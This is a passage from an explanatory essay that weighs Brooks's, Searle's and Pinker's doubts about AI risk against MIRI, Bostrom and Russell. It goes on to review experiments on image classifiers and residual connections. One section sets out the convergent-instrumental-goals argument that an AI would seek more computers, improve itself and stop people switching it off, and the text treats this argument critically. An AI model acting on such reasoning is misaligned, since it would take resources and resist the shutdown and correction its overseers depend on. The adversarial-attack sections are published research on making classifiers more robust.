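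Engineers probably don't have to develop abilities in the order that evolution did. One ability may have appeared before another because the later one makes use of it, but it may also have appeared first because animals cannot live without it. Each of our ancestors had to survive with the abilities it already had. A creature that could reason but not sense its surroundings would have starved, so natural selection could not have started with reasoning. Engineers can start with it because they supply the electricity, type in the data and make the repairs. Brooks complained that AlphaGo depended on 200 engineers for such things, but that support allows engineers to build abilities in a different order.

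Aircraft also gained abilities in a different order from birds. Aeroplanes crossed oceans decades before one could perch on a branch, but birds could not have gone that long without being able to land.

The evolutionary dates cannot rule out that reasoning depends on older abilities. People may reason about time or argument with mental machinery that first evolved for moving through space, and if so, an engineer might have to build an equivalent. But establishing this would take evidence about how reasoning works, and how long ago fish evolved does not provide it.

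Moravec's paradox is also a generalisation about the methods of its day, and image classifiers are a partial exception to it. Naming the objects in a photograph is a perceptual task, but machines became good at it in the years after 2012, while still poor at everyday common sense.

### A definition of intelligence without senses

The claim that intelligence need not involve any perception is easier to test with a definition of intelligence that does not mention people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who later became senior researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known one. They compared ten definitions, mostly from psychologists, and summarised what these had in common as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this definition mathematically.

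In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action. The environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number for how good the agent's situation is. The agent's intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action from everything that has happened so far.
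- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
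- 2 to the power −K(μ) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is the weighted sum over all environments, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

The weights are a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already reward people for using it. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its fifth term is 58, which an examiner would mark wrong.

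Some of Legg and Hutter's example environments send no observations, so the reward is the agent's only input. Two such environments show what the definition requires. In each, the agent can choose "up" or "down" as often as it likes. In environment A, "up" earns 1/2 on the first turn, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, and "down" earns nothing. Environment B gives the same rewards for "down" and nothing for "up". The most an agent can earn in either is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which adds up to 1. Suppose the shortest program for A has 3 bits and the shortest for B has 4 (real programs would be longer), so the weights are 1/8 and 1/16.

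An agent with no input cannot tell which environment it is in, so it has to follow the same policy in both. The best it can do is always to choose "up", because A has the greater weight. It earns 1 in A and 0 in B, and these two environments contribute

$$\tfrac{1}{8} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{16} \times 0 = 0.125$$

to its score. Now take an agent that receives the rewards. It tries "up" once, continues if this pays, and otherwise switches to "down" for good. In A it still earns 1. In B it loses the first payment of 1/2 and earns all the others, which add up to 1/2. Its contribution is

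$$\tfrac{1}{8} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{16} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.156$$

The second agent has no sight, hearing or touch, but it scores higher than any agent without input could. A camera would not help it, because these environments contain nothing to see.

On this definition, intelligence does not require vision, but it does require perception if "perception" includes any incoming signal. An agent without input can earn some reward through luck or built-in knowledge, but it cannot learn which environment it is in. Input is necessary outside the formula too, since even a machine that only proves theorems has to receive the theorem.

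The full sum also includes environments whose observations carry useful information, in some cases as camera pixels. An agent that could not interpret pixels would lose reward in those cases. An agent with a very high score would therefore have to learn to use almost any signal it received, including pictures, though it would not need eyes of its own. This requirement is closer to Brooks's position than the comparison with aeroplanes suggests.

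The definition also supports him on narrow systems. Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov, because it does well in one fairly complex environment and badly everywhere else. They give a higher score to a crude program that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. An image classifier would score low for the same reason as Deep Blue.

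There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the formula. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score with a large sample of simulated environments. They also admit that using a different reference computer can change which of two agents ranks higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The environments that are simplest to describe also differ from the ones that people care about, such as hospitals.

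The formula concerns what the word "intelligence" requires, whereas Brooks was mostly talking about what engineers can build. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter calls AIXI, considers every computable environment it might be in and every possible future. It has no built-in senses or body, and no computer could run it. Brooks could accept the definition and still think the only practical way to build an agent with a high score is to start with robots.

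### Deep Blue and Searle

The remaining claim is that a machine can be dangerous without volition. Searle rejected it more directly than Brooks did. He argued that Kasparov could play chess only because he was conscious of playing it, and of a thousand other things such as the threat to his queen, while Deep Blue was conscious of nothing and so did not literally play. Searle wrote that a superintelligent computer would likewise have no real motives, so it could not be malicious and there was no danger of it setting out to destroy anyone. The argument predates Bostrom's book. In a 1999 letter to The New York Review of Books, the inventor Ray Kurzweil had already accused Searle of misreading what he had written about Deep Blue.

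Searle bases his argument on a distinction between facts that hold whatever anyone thinks and facts that depend on an observer. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* illustrates the distinction with a computer that adds 2 and 2. The computer produces a mark that means "four" only because people read it that way, so in Searle's view the machine does not compute anything on its own. Human consciousness, by contrast, does not depend on anyone's interpretation.

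MIRI used Deep Blue to argue against him. A person trapped on a giant chessboard, where a robotic knight controlled by Deep Blue could crush them, would want to know which positions the program tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so. They would not care whether it meets a philosopher's definition of a chess player. MIRI says that Bostrom imagines something like Deep Blue, but with expertise in arranging physical things in general instead of chess pieces. Such a machine will have the same effects whether or not we describe it as having goals and beliefs.

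Searle himself supplied much of this reply. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes him conceding that for flying aeroplanes, driving cars and winning at chess, appropriate behaviour is enough and nobody need care whether the computer is conscious. But a computer can also crash an aeroplane without being conscious. Hibbard concluded that the danger lies in behaviour, and pointed to the effort Google had put into making its self-driving cars safe. The distinction between kinds of fact does not help Searle here either, because if a computer's output opens the gates of a dam, the water comes through however anyone interprets the signal.

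If Searle is right about what malice is, his argument shows that an unconscious machine cannot be malicious in the full human sense, but not that it would be safe. To show that, he would have to prove that an unconscious machine could never plan well enough to do great harm. He does not try, because he thinks behaviour without the right inner processes is irrelevant. MIRI admits that nobody can rule out that human-level planning requires something like consciousness. If it does, a superintelligence would be conscious. It would still be about as dangerous, and people would also have a duty to consider its welfare.

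MIRI quotes Bostrom as calling his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a footnote, he disagrees with Searle and says that a superintelligent machine could have true intentionality (thoughts that are really about something), but that this seems irrelevant to his concerns.

The Deep Blue analogy answers Searle's point about consciousness well, but it hardly addresses Brooks's doubts about whether anyone can build a more general machine. Deep Blue's programmers gave it the exact rules of chess, and it received an exact description of every position. Legg and Hutter note that if someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. MIRI accepts that a general version would need much more general methods and would have to learn the rules of each new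 environment. Achieving that is most of the work, and Brooks thinks it is very far away.

### Badly chosen objectives

In the comment that FHI reprinted, Russell measures the quality of a decision by its expected utility. The machine has a utility function, normally supplied by its designer, that assigns a number to each outcome. An action's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the machine takes that action. A more capable machine finds actions with higher expected utility. Russell's worry about badly chosen goals is that the utility function may leave out something people care about.

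Russell argues that if a situation has *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, the machine will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a machine divides 100 litres of water a day between a field and a stream, and its objective is to make the crop grow as much as possible. The objective depends on only one of the two variables, the water sent to the field. If every extra litre helps the crop, the best plan sends all 100 litres to the field and none to the stream. The fish in the stream lose their water because the designer left them out of the objective, not because the machine is hostile to them. Russell compares this with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

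His "often" is a necessary qualification. The stream runs dry because it and the field share one supply. If they had separate supplies, draining the stream would not help the field. The harm also grows with how much the machine can control, which is why Russell was most concerned about a capable system connected through the internet to much of the world's infrastructure.

MIRI gives the real example of the trading firm Knight Capital. In 2012, defective code made millions of trades in forty-five minutes and cost the firm $440 million. This shows that software can do great damage without wanting anything. It shows less about intelligence, since the program was not clever and a cleverer one might have lost less. The program also lacked the behaviour that most worries Bostrom, which is acting to stop people from shutting it down.

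### Goals and the means to them

The psychologist Steven Pinker, another contributor to the Edge conversation, thought this worry confused intelligence with ambition. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argued that the goal has a separate source. In his view, despots want to dominate people because natural selection shaped their brains, whereas an engineered system would not have evolved that way. Pinker suggested that AI might just as well develop along what he called female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to kill innocents or rule the world.

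In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”*, MIRI welcomed Pinker's premise that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. But MIRI denied that Pinker's conclusion follows, because different final goals can call for the same means. A machine whose only goal was to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could calculate more if it had more computers, if it improved its own program, and if nobody switched it off or gave it another goal. Bostrom calls such means convergent instrumental goals. No designer has to put them in, and the machine does not have to value them for their own sake. MIRI gave the comparison of an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them.

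Pinker shows that a machine need not want power as an end, and the reply that it might seek power as a means is a good one. But MIRI goes further and says that taking over the world is a really good idea for almost any goal a superhuman AI could have. That claim depends on the goal having no natural stopping point. A machine whose goal is to calculate the first thousand digits of pi would finish in a fraction of a second and gain very little from a second computer. MIRI knows of this objection and refers readers to Bostrom's book for the answer.

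The argument also depends on which actions the machine can consider. Deep Blue would have played better with twice as many processors, but it could not try to get them because its search covered only chess moves. An ordinary classifier poses even less of this danger, since it does not compare plans at all. Pinker is right to be calm about systems like these. The argument about means begins to apply when a system compares long sequences of actions in the real world. How strongly real systems of that kind behave as the argument predicts is an empirical question.

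Lanier thought that the discussion put the danger in the wrong place. He imagined cheap killer drones that anyone could print at home, and argued that society should worry about the drones themselves, because they would kill people whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm sent them out. MIRI answered that this was like saying that humans rule the planet because of their limbs and not their intelligence. Lanier's comparison works because he gives every attacker the same finished weapon. Someone first has to design the drones, get hold of the printers and avoid being caught, and a more intelligent attacker would do all of these better.

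## Experiments on what image classifiers see

Brooks based his arguments about machine vision mostly on single examples, such as an imagined collage or a stop sign with tape on it. Other researchers have altered thousands of pictures in controlled ways and compared how networks and people label them. Most of the famous results date from 2013 to 2019, so they are good evidence about the classifiers Brooks was describing but weaker evidence about newer ones.

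### Small changes that alter the label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started with pictures that a network labelled correctly. They chose a wrong label and used a program to search for the smallest change in the pixels that would make the network give that label. The search succeeded for every picture they tried. They got AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, to label a whole set of photographs "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), less than two of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. People could hardly see the difference. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example.

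Random changes to an image reduce a classifier's accuracy far less than carefully chosen ones do. On pictures of handwritten digits, carefully chosen changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

Some adversarial examples also work on networks they weren't designed for. Digits altered to fool a network with two layers of 200 units gave a network with two layers of 100 units an error rate of 20.3%, while larger random changes caused it no errors. Digits altered to fool the smaller network gave the larger one an error rate of only 6.6%. The weakness therefore can't come purely from how one network happened to be trained, though much of each attack is specific to its target.

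Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that adversarial examples work because many small changes to a picture add up. A classifier with no hidden layers computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker can raise a label's score by increasing each value that has a positive weight and decreasing each value that has a negative one. If the picture has *n* values, the weights have an average size of *m*, and the attacker can change each value by at most ε, the score can rise by up to ε × *m* × *n*.

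A colour picture 224 pixels high and wide contains 150,528 values. Suppose they run from 0 to 1, the weights for "salamander" have an average size of 0.01, and the attacker changes each value by 1/255, the smallest step the file can store. Each change adds only about 0.00004 to the score, but together they add

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

The cat picture used earlier to explain probabilities had scores of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for salamander. If the salamander score rises to 5.9 and the others stay the same, the probability of "salamander" goes from 0.04 to 0.93. If the attacker instead chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel out. With weights all of size 0.01, the salamander score would typically move by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less.

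A deep network is not a single weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves enough like one near any given picture. Their attack uses backpropagation to find how the loss depends on each pixel value, and then moves every value by the same small amount in the direction that increases the loss:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label, θ the network's weights, *J* the loss and η the change. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. The attack takes one step instead of a long search. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), it caused error rates of about 63 to 69% on ImageNet with changes of 2 to 32 brightness steps.

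Those figures only partly fit the explanation. In a linear classifier, a change sixteen times as large would move the scores sixteen times as far, but here the error rate hardly depended on the size of the change. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity directly. A network that sets negative sums to zero divides its possible inputs into many regions, and its output is linear within each one. The paper found that a picture and its altered version lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Addition explains how tiny changes can have a large effect, but it does not fully explain the behavior of deep networks.

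Goodfellow and colleagues also added altered pictures to the training set, which reduced one digit classifier's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the retrained classifier was wrong, it still gave its answer an average probability of 81.4%. Such training has improved since, but it hasn't solved the problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues reported a classifier that still got about a quarter of small photographs wrong under attack. The best networks at the time were almost perfect on unaltered ones.

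### The altered stop sign

In his 2018 essay, Brooks described the stop sign example as a failure of a vision system for an autonomous car. The experiment behind it used a more modest system, a classifier that Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues built themselves for *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). The classifier had three convolutional layers, which slide filters over a picture, and chose among 17 common American road signs with 91% accuracy on its test pictures.

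The researchers had full access to the classifier's weights, so they could calculate where to put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They wanted the stickers to work from many positions, so their program used photographs taken from different distances and angles, along with copies with altered brightness and cropping. It also limited the stickers to colours that a printer could reproduce.

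The classifier's top prediction was a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign at all 15 combinations of distance and angle, up to 40 feet away, though often with low confidence. From five feet away and 15 degrees to one side, it gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 0.39 and "stop" 0.30. The researchers then filmed the sign with a phone while driving towards it at up to 20 miles per hour, and the attack worked in 84.8% of the frames they checked.

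A person had cropped each frame to show the sign. With partly random cropping, the attack still worked about 70% of the time. But a car must first find the sign in a wide view of the street, using a different program called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the attack failed against such programs. Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had since extended their method to YOLO, a widely used detector. The original experiment therefore leaves open whether cars would have driven past the sign.

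The experiment also gives little support to Brooks's conclusion that the classifier missed the sign's redness because networks do not correct for changing light. In the same tests, the classifier correctly labelled every picture of the sign without stickers, so changes of light did not cause the mistakes. Even a classifier that relied on redness could make these mistakes if the stickers added more to the score for "speed limit 45" than redness added to the score for "stop".

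### Patterns that people cannot see

Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it, because they thought the networks had not learned the real concepts that the labels name, much as Brooks said of "catness". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued instead that classifiers use patterns that really do go with the labels, but that some of these patterns are invisible to people and easy to disturb.

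They define a feature as any rule that turns a picture *x* into a number *f(x)*. Suppose there are two labels, with *y* = +1 for cats and *y* = −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if *f(x)* tends to have the same sign as the label. It is also non-robust if an attacker who may add a small change δ to each picture can reverse this tendency:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] > 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

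The symbol E stands for the average over all pictures. In an invented example, a robust feature such as a measure of ear shape might average 0.5 on ordinary pictures and 0.4 after the worst small change. A faint pattern in the fur might average 0.3 on ordinary pictures but −0.5 after the worst small change, so it is not robust. Training favours both features because both reduce the loss on ordinary pictures.

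To check whether such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, picked a random label such as "cat", and altered the photograph imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat" in the training set, though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs.

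On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6%. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, it should have done little better than guess. In a harder version of the experiment, every picture of one kind received the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Networks trained this way still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.

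This is strong evidence that classifiers use some real and useful patterns that people can't see. But Ilyas and colleagues noted that another researcher had made adversarial examples that don't exploit such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", flaws specific to one set of weights. People can also perceive some of what classifiers respond to. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments on two methods of making adversarial images in which people agreed with the machine's labels well above chance.

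The result partly supports Brooks's argument and partly weakens it. As he said, the classifier's category is not a person's idea of a cat, since it is built partly on patterns people can't see. But it contains more information about cats than a mere facade would, and his critics had always maintained that a machine need not see as people do.

### Shape against texture

People recognise most objects by shape, so they can identify a cat from a line drawing. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks do the same. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network, the type of image network described so far.) They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and picked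 one of 16 categories. The networks labelled the same images.

The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape share} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

If a network shown images with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture answers "cat" 20 times, "elephant" 60 times and something else 20 times, its shape share is 20/80, or 25%. People had a shape share of 95.9%. AlexNet had 42.9%, and ResNet-50, a deeper network from 2015, had 22.1%.

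The same design could learn to rely on shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape share rose to 81%. Another network, trained on both the repainted and original pictures and then tuned on the originals, was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs than the standard network and clearly better at locating objects. The preference for texture therefore came from the training pictures, where texture was usually enough, rather than from a limit of deep learning.

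Later papers have criticised the experiment. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the repainting spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covered more of the picture than the object did. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. The supposed textures also contained bits of shape, which *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) illustrates by tracing the outlines left in them.

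Even without these flaws, the test would measure which cue a network follows when two conflict. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) distinguishes this from how much the network depends on each cue in ordinary recognition, and notes that its middle layers may represent shape even when shape doesn't decide the answer. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time. When they smoothed away fine texture but kept most edges, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy, so it cannot have relied mostly on texture. People kept 98%. A newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 93%, and CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, kept 95%.

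### Patches and collages

The best support for Brooks's prediction that a network would label a collage of baby parts "baby" comes from a classifier designed to ignore how the parts of a picture fit together. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes networks that score each small patch of a picture separately and then average the scores, regardless of where the patches are. Such a network would therefore give a picture of five loose wheels a higher score for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

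With patches 33 pixels wide, each about 2% of the picture, the network's five guesses included the correct label 87.6% of the time. With patches 17 pixels wide, they included it 80.5% of the time, about the same as AlexNet. A network can evidently do fairly well on ImageNet, the contest that had impressed many people in 2012, without any information about how the parts of an object are arranged.

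The patches that counted most were often ones a person would not pick. The network recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by human fingers on a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. It recognised book jackets by their lettering, so it labelled a miniskirt with lettering "book jacket". In one photograph of a cleaver, it took the edges of green cucumber slices for a Granny Smith apple. The fingers fit Brooks's description well, since they correlate with tench in photographs but are not part of the fish.

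Ordinary networks can combine distant parts of a picture, but older ones did so only weakly. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with a program that kept local patterns and destroyed the overall layout. The accuracy of VGG-16, a widely used network from 2014, fell from 90.1% to 79.4%, while many of the pictures became very hard for people to recognize. In another test, they blanked out patches one at a time and then all together. If patches contribute independently, their separate effects should add up to the joint effect. For VGG-16 they nearly did when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. The effects added up less closely in deeper and more accurate networks, so those networks used relations over longer distances.

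Burgert and colleagues made images closer to collages by cutting photographs into a grid of squares and shuffling the squares. They showed these images to networks and to 20 people. This table gives the share of their original accuracy that the networks and the people kept.

| | 3 × 3 squares, shuffled | 6 × 6 squares, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% |
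| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% |

The older network had the lowest score, which is the best result on Brooks's test, because a high score means that jumbled pictures still get the original label. By that standard, people and CLIP were the most easily fooled. The people could see that the pictures were jumbled, but they could only choose one of 16 category names or "not clear", so they labeled a jumbled dog "dog". A classifier with a fixed list of labels is always in that position. Its answer to a collage shows whether it can use the parts, but not whether anything inside it registers that they are in the wrong places.

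There are other reasons to be cautious about the table. Burgert and colleagues chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them confidently, and people saw each one for only a fifth of a second. The seams between squares may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Some modern training methods also alter pictures in similar ways, so the newer networks may have been trained on similar images.

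Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, avoided some of these difficulties. They cut silhouettes of animals in two, flipped one half from left to right, and rejoined the halves so that the outline remained continuous. A bear altered this way still has its ears, its legs and most of its curves, but they no longer fit together as a bear's do. People recognised fewer of the altered animals than the intact ones, while the networks did about as well on both. Neither training that favoured shape nor several more brain-like designs removed this difference between networks and people. The result supports Brooks better than the shuffled squares do, because changing the whole arrangement impaired people's recognition but hardly affected the networks'.

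### Familiar objects in unfamiliar positions

Photographs on the web tend to show objects as people like to photograph them, so a classifier can learn that chairs stand upright in dining rooms. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked people to photograph household objects at home and told them which positions, rooms and camera angles to use. A chair might lie on its side on a bathroom floor. The pictures were used only for testing, and networks that had done well on ImageNet scored some 40 to 45 percentage points lower on them than on ImageNet.

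Later networks recovered much of this loss. In 2021, OpenAI reported that CLIP labelled about 72% of the ObjectNet pictures correctly, while a ResNet with the same accuracy on ImageNet managed about 33%. CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet rather than from ImageNet's categories. The two systems' equal scores on ImageNet thus gave no sign of the gap on ObjectNet, which is why Brooks warned against inferring competence from performance. But CLIP's large gain also shows that broader training can largely remove this kind of failure.

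ObjectNet is an easier test than the one Brooks sets for a machine with a two-year-old's skill. It shows ordinary objects in unusual positions, such as a dining chair tipped over, while Brooks's test includes recognising oddly shaped chairs by what they are for.

### Cats, dogs and salamanders

Training does not reward a network for placing cats nearer to dogs than to salamanders, a comparison Brooks made on Robohub. Networks still learn some similarities of this kind. When Geirhos and colleagues showed a ResNet-50 a normal photograph of a cat, it assigned 71.1% to "tabby cat", 17.3% to "grey fox" and 3.3% to "Siamese cat". A fox is also a furry mammal with pointed ears, so the network had some measure of similarity, but it ranked the fox above another breed of cat. When the picture showed only elephant skin, the labels after "Indian elephant" were "indri", a kind of lemur, and "black swan".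 These animals have little in common with an elephant except perhaps dark patches.

A single photograph is weak evidence, but larger studies have found that networks learn some order among their categories. Szegedy and colleagues found that the pictures that most strongly activated a given combination of AlexNet's units were usually related in meaning. Bilal and colleagues found in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2018) that classifiers mostly confuse labels within the same broad group, such as one breed of dog with another. Brooks was too pessimistic if he meant that classifiers would treat cats as no more similar to dogs than to salamanders.

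A more exacting test compares which pictures a network and people treat as similar. Psychologists show a person three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. To run the same test on a network, researchers can take the list of numbers it computes for each picture just before the final scores. They measure how similar two pictures are by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The network's odd one out is the picture that isn't in the most similar pair.

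Suppose, to keep the lists short, that a network gives (2, 1, 0) for a cat, (2, 0, 1) for a dog and (0, 1, 2) for a salamander. The similarity of cat and dog is 2×2 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 4. The similarity is only 1 for cat and salamander and 2 for dog and salamander, so the salamander is the odd one out, as it would be for nearly everyone. If the first number measured green background instead of fur, the same arithmetic could group a cat on a lawn with a salamander on a leaf.

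Burgert and colleagues cite 2023 work by Lukas Muttenthaler and others, which found that a network's agreement with human concepts depends more on what it is trained to do than on its size. This supports Brooks's remark that more computing power alone would not be enough. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) found that strong recent vision models did not accurately capture all the levels at which people sort things, from breeds of dog up to living and non-living things.

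The researchers also found a way to reduce the gap. They first adjusted one model until its odd-one-out choices resembled people's. They then used it to make such choices for far more pictures than people could judge, and trained other models on the results. The adjusted models agreed with people better at every level. They also did better on other tasks, such as learning a category from few examples and labelling pictures unlike those in training. A deep network can therefore learn the broad order of kinds, and doing so helps with more than imitating people. But ordinary training supplied only part of that order, and the rest came from human judgements.

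### Colour in changing light

Colour constancy is the ability to allow for changing light when judging colours. Brooks doubted that networks would acquire it in ordinary training, because the pictures have no detailed colour labels and the necessary computations are complex. He argued that animals have it because evolution built it in.

His reasoning about labels is plausible. Training a network to classify everyday objects does little to make it get colours right. When Burgert and colleagues removed all colour from their photographs, the ResNet-50 with basic training kept 92% of its accuracy and people kept almost all of theirs. Networks do learn to use colour where the labels depend on it. Removing colour reduced accuracy much more for networks trained on most of the study's medical image collections, where stains and skin tones help to identify disease.

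Neural networks can also learn colour constancy. Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, trained networks to name the surface colours of objects in computer-generated scenes under many different lights. The networks did this well under lights that had not occurred in training, but less well when the researchers removed clues from the rest of the scene, which people also use to judge colour.

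These networks were trained on the labels that Brooks said were missing from ordinary training sets. The experiment shows that evolution doesn't have to build in the ability, but it doesn't show how much of the ability a network acquires from object labels alone.

### How far Brooks was right

Brooks was largely right about how the classifiers of his day handled collages. They could name most pictures from small parts, and they made little use of how distant parts fit together. He was wrong to treat the label as proof of this, since people also call a jumbled dog a "dog" when they have no better option. Later classifiers use relations between parts that are farther apart and cope far better with unfamiliar views, but the flipped silhouettes suggest that as late as 2022 many still neglected the overall arrangement that people depend on. Brooks's prediction is a fairer test of multimodal models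 than of classifiers, because a model that can describe a picture in sentences can be asked whether the picture is a collage.

His claim about cats and dogs was too strong even in 2014 if he was talking about which categories are similar. If he meant understanding what kind of thing a cat is, the classifier's use of fingers to identify a tench is good evidence for him, and so are the levels of abstraction that Muttenthaler and colleagues found missing from much newer models. Those models improved after training on human judgements, so the gap came from their training rather than from deep learning itself.

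Brooks's argument about colour was his weakest. Changing light does not explain the stop sign case, and networks can learn to correct for such changes from suitable examples. His narrower point, that training on labelled photographs does little to teach a network this correction, may well be true. But that supports using different training data, whereas Brooks used it to argue for building the ability in ahead of time.

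## What general-purpose models took from image classifiers

Language models contain several parts that researchers first tested on photographs, although image classifiers did not themselves turn into language models. Both kinds of network pass numbers through layers of weighted sums, and engineers use backpropagation to adjust the weights and reduce a loss. Both usually run on graphics processors, which were designed for video games and do thousands of multiplications at once. Backpropagation was already decades old by the ImageNet contest of 2012, and Brooks traces the foundation of the recent successes to "linear threshold systems" developed by 1960. But the contest persuaded many more people that larger networks and datasets were worth paying for.

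### Residual connections

After 2012, engineers made classifiers more accurate partly by adding layers, until extra layers began to make them worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, compared networks with 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet. With one guess per picture, the shallower network had an error rate of 27.94% and the deeper one 28.54%. The deeper network also did worse on its own training pictures, so memorising them was not the problem. A deeper network can always match a shallower one by copying its layers and letting the extra ones pass their input along unchanged, but training evidently had difficulty finding that solution.

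The remedy was to add the input of a small group of layers to the group's output:

$$y = x + F(x)$$

Here *x* is the list of numbers that enters the group, *F(x)* is what the layers compute from it, and *y* is the list that goes on to the next group. The layers have to learn only the change from *x* to *y*. Suppose the group works best if it leaves its input unchanged. Ordinary layers would need weights that reproduce every possible input. When *x* is added to *F(x)*, all the weights can be zero. If *x* is (2, 1), then *F(x)* is (0, 0) and *y* is still (2, 1).

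These residual connections reduced the 34-layer network's error rate to 25.03% and left the 18-layer network's almost unchanged at 27.88%. A combination of such networks, some with 152 layers, won the 2015 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 3.57% when allowed five guesses per picture.

A common explanation is that the addition helps backpropagation. The slope of *y* with respect to *x* is 1 plus the slope of *F*, so a correction can travel back through many groups without shrinking to nothing. But He and colleagues found that corrections did not shrink to nothing in their ordinary deep networks either. They left the cause of the original difficulty for later research.

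### Attention and the next word

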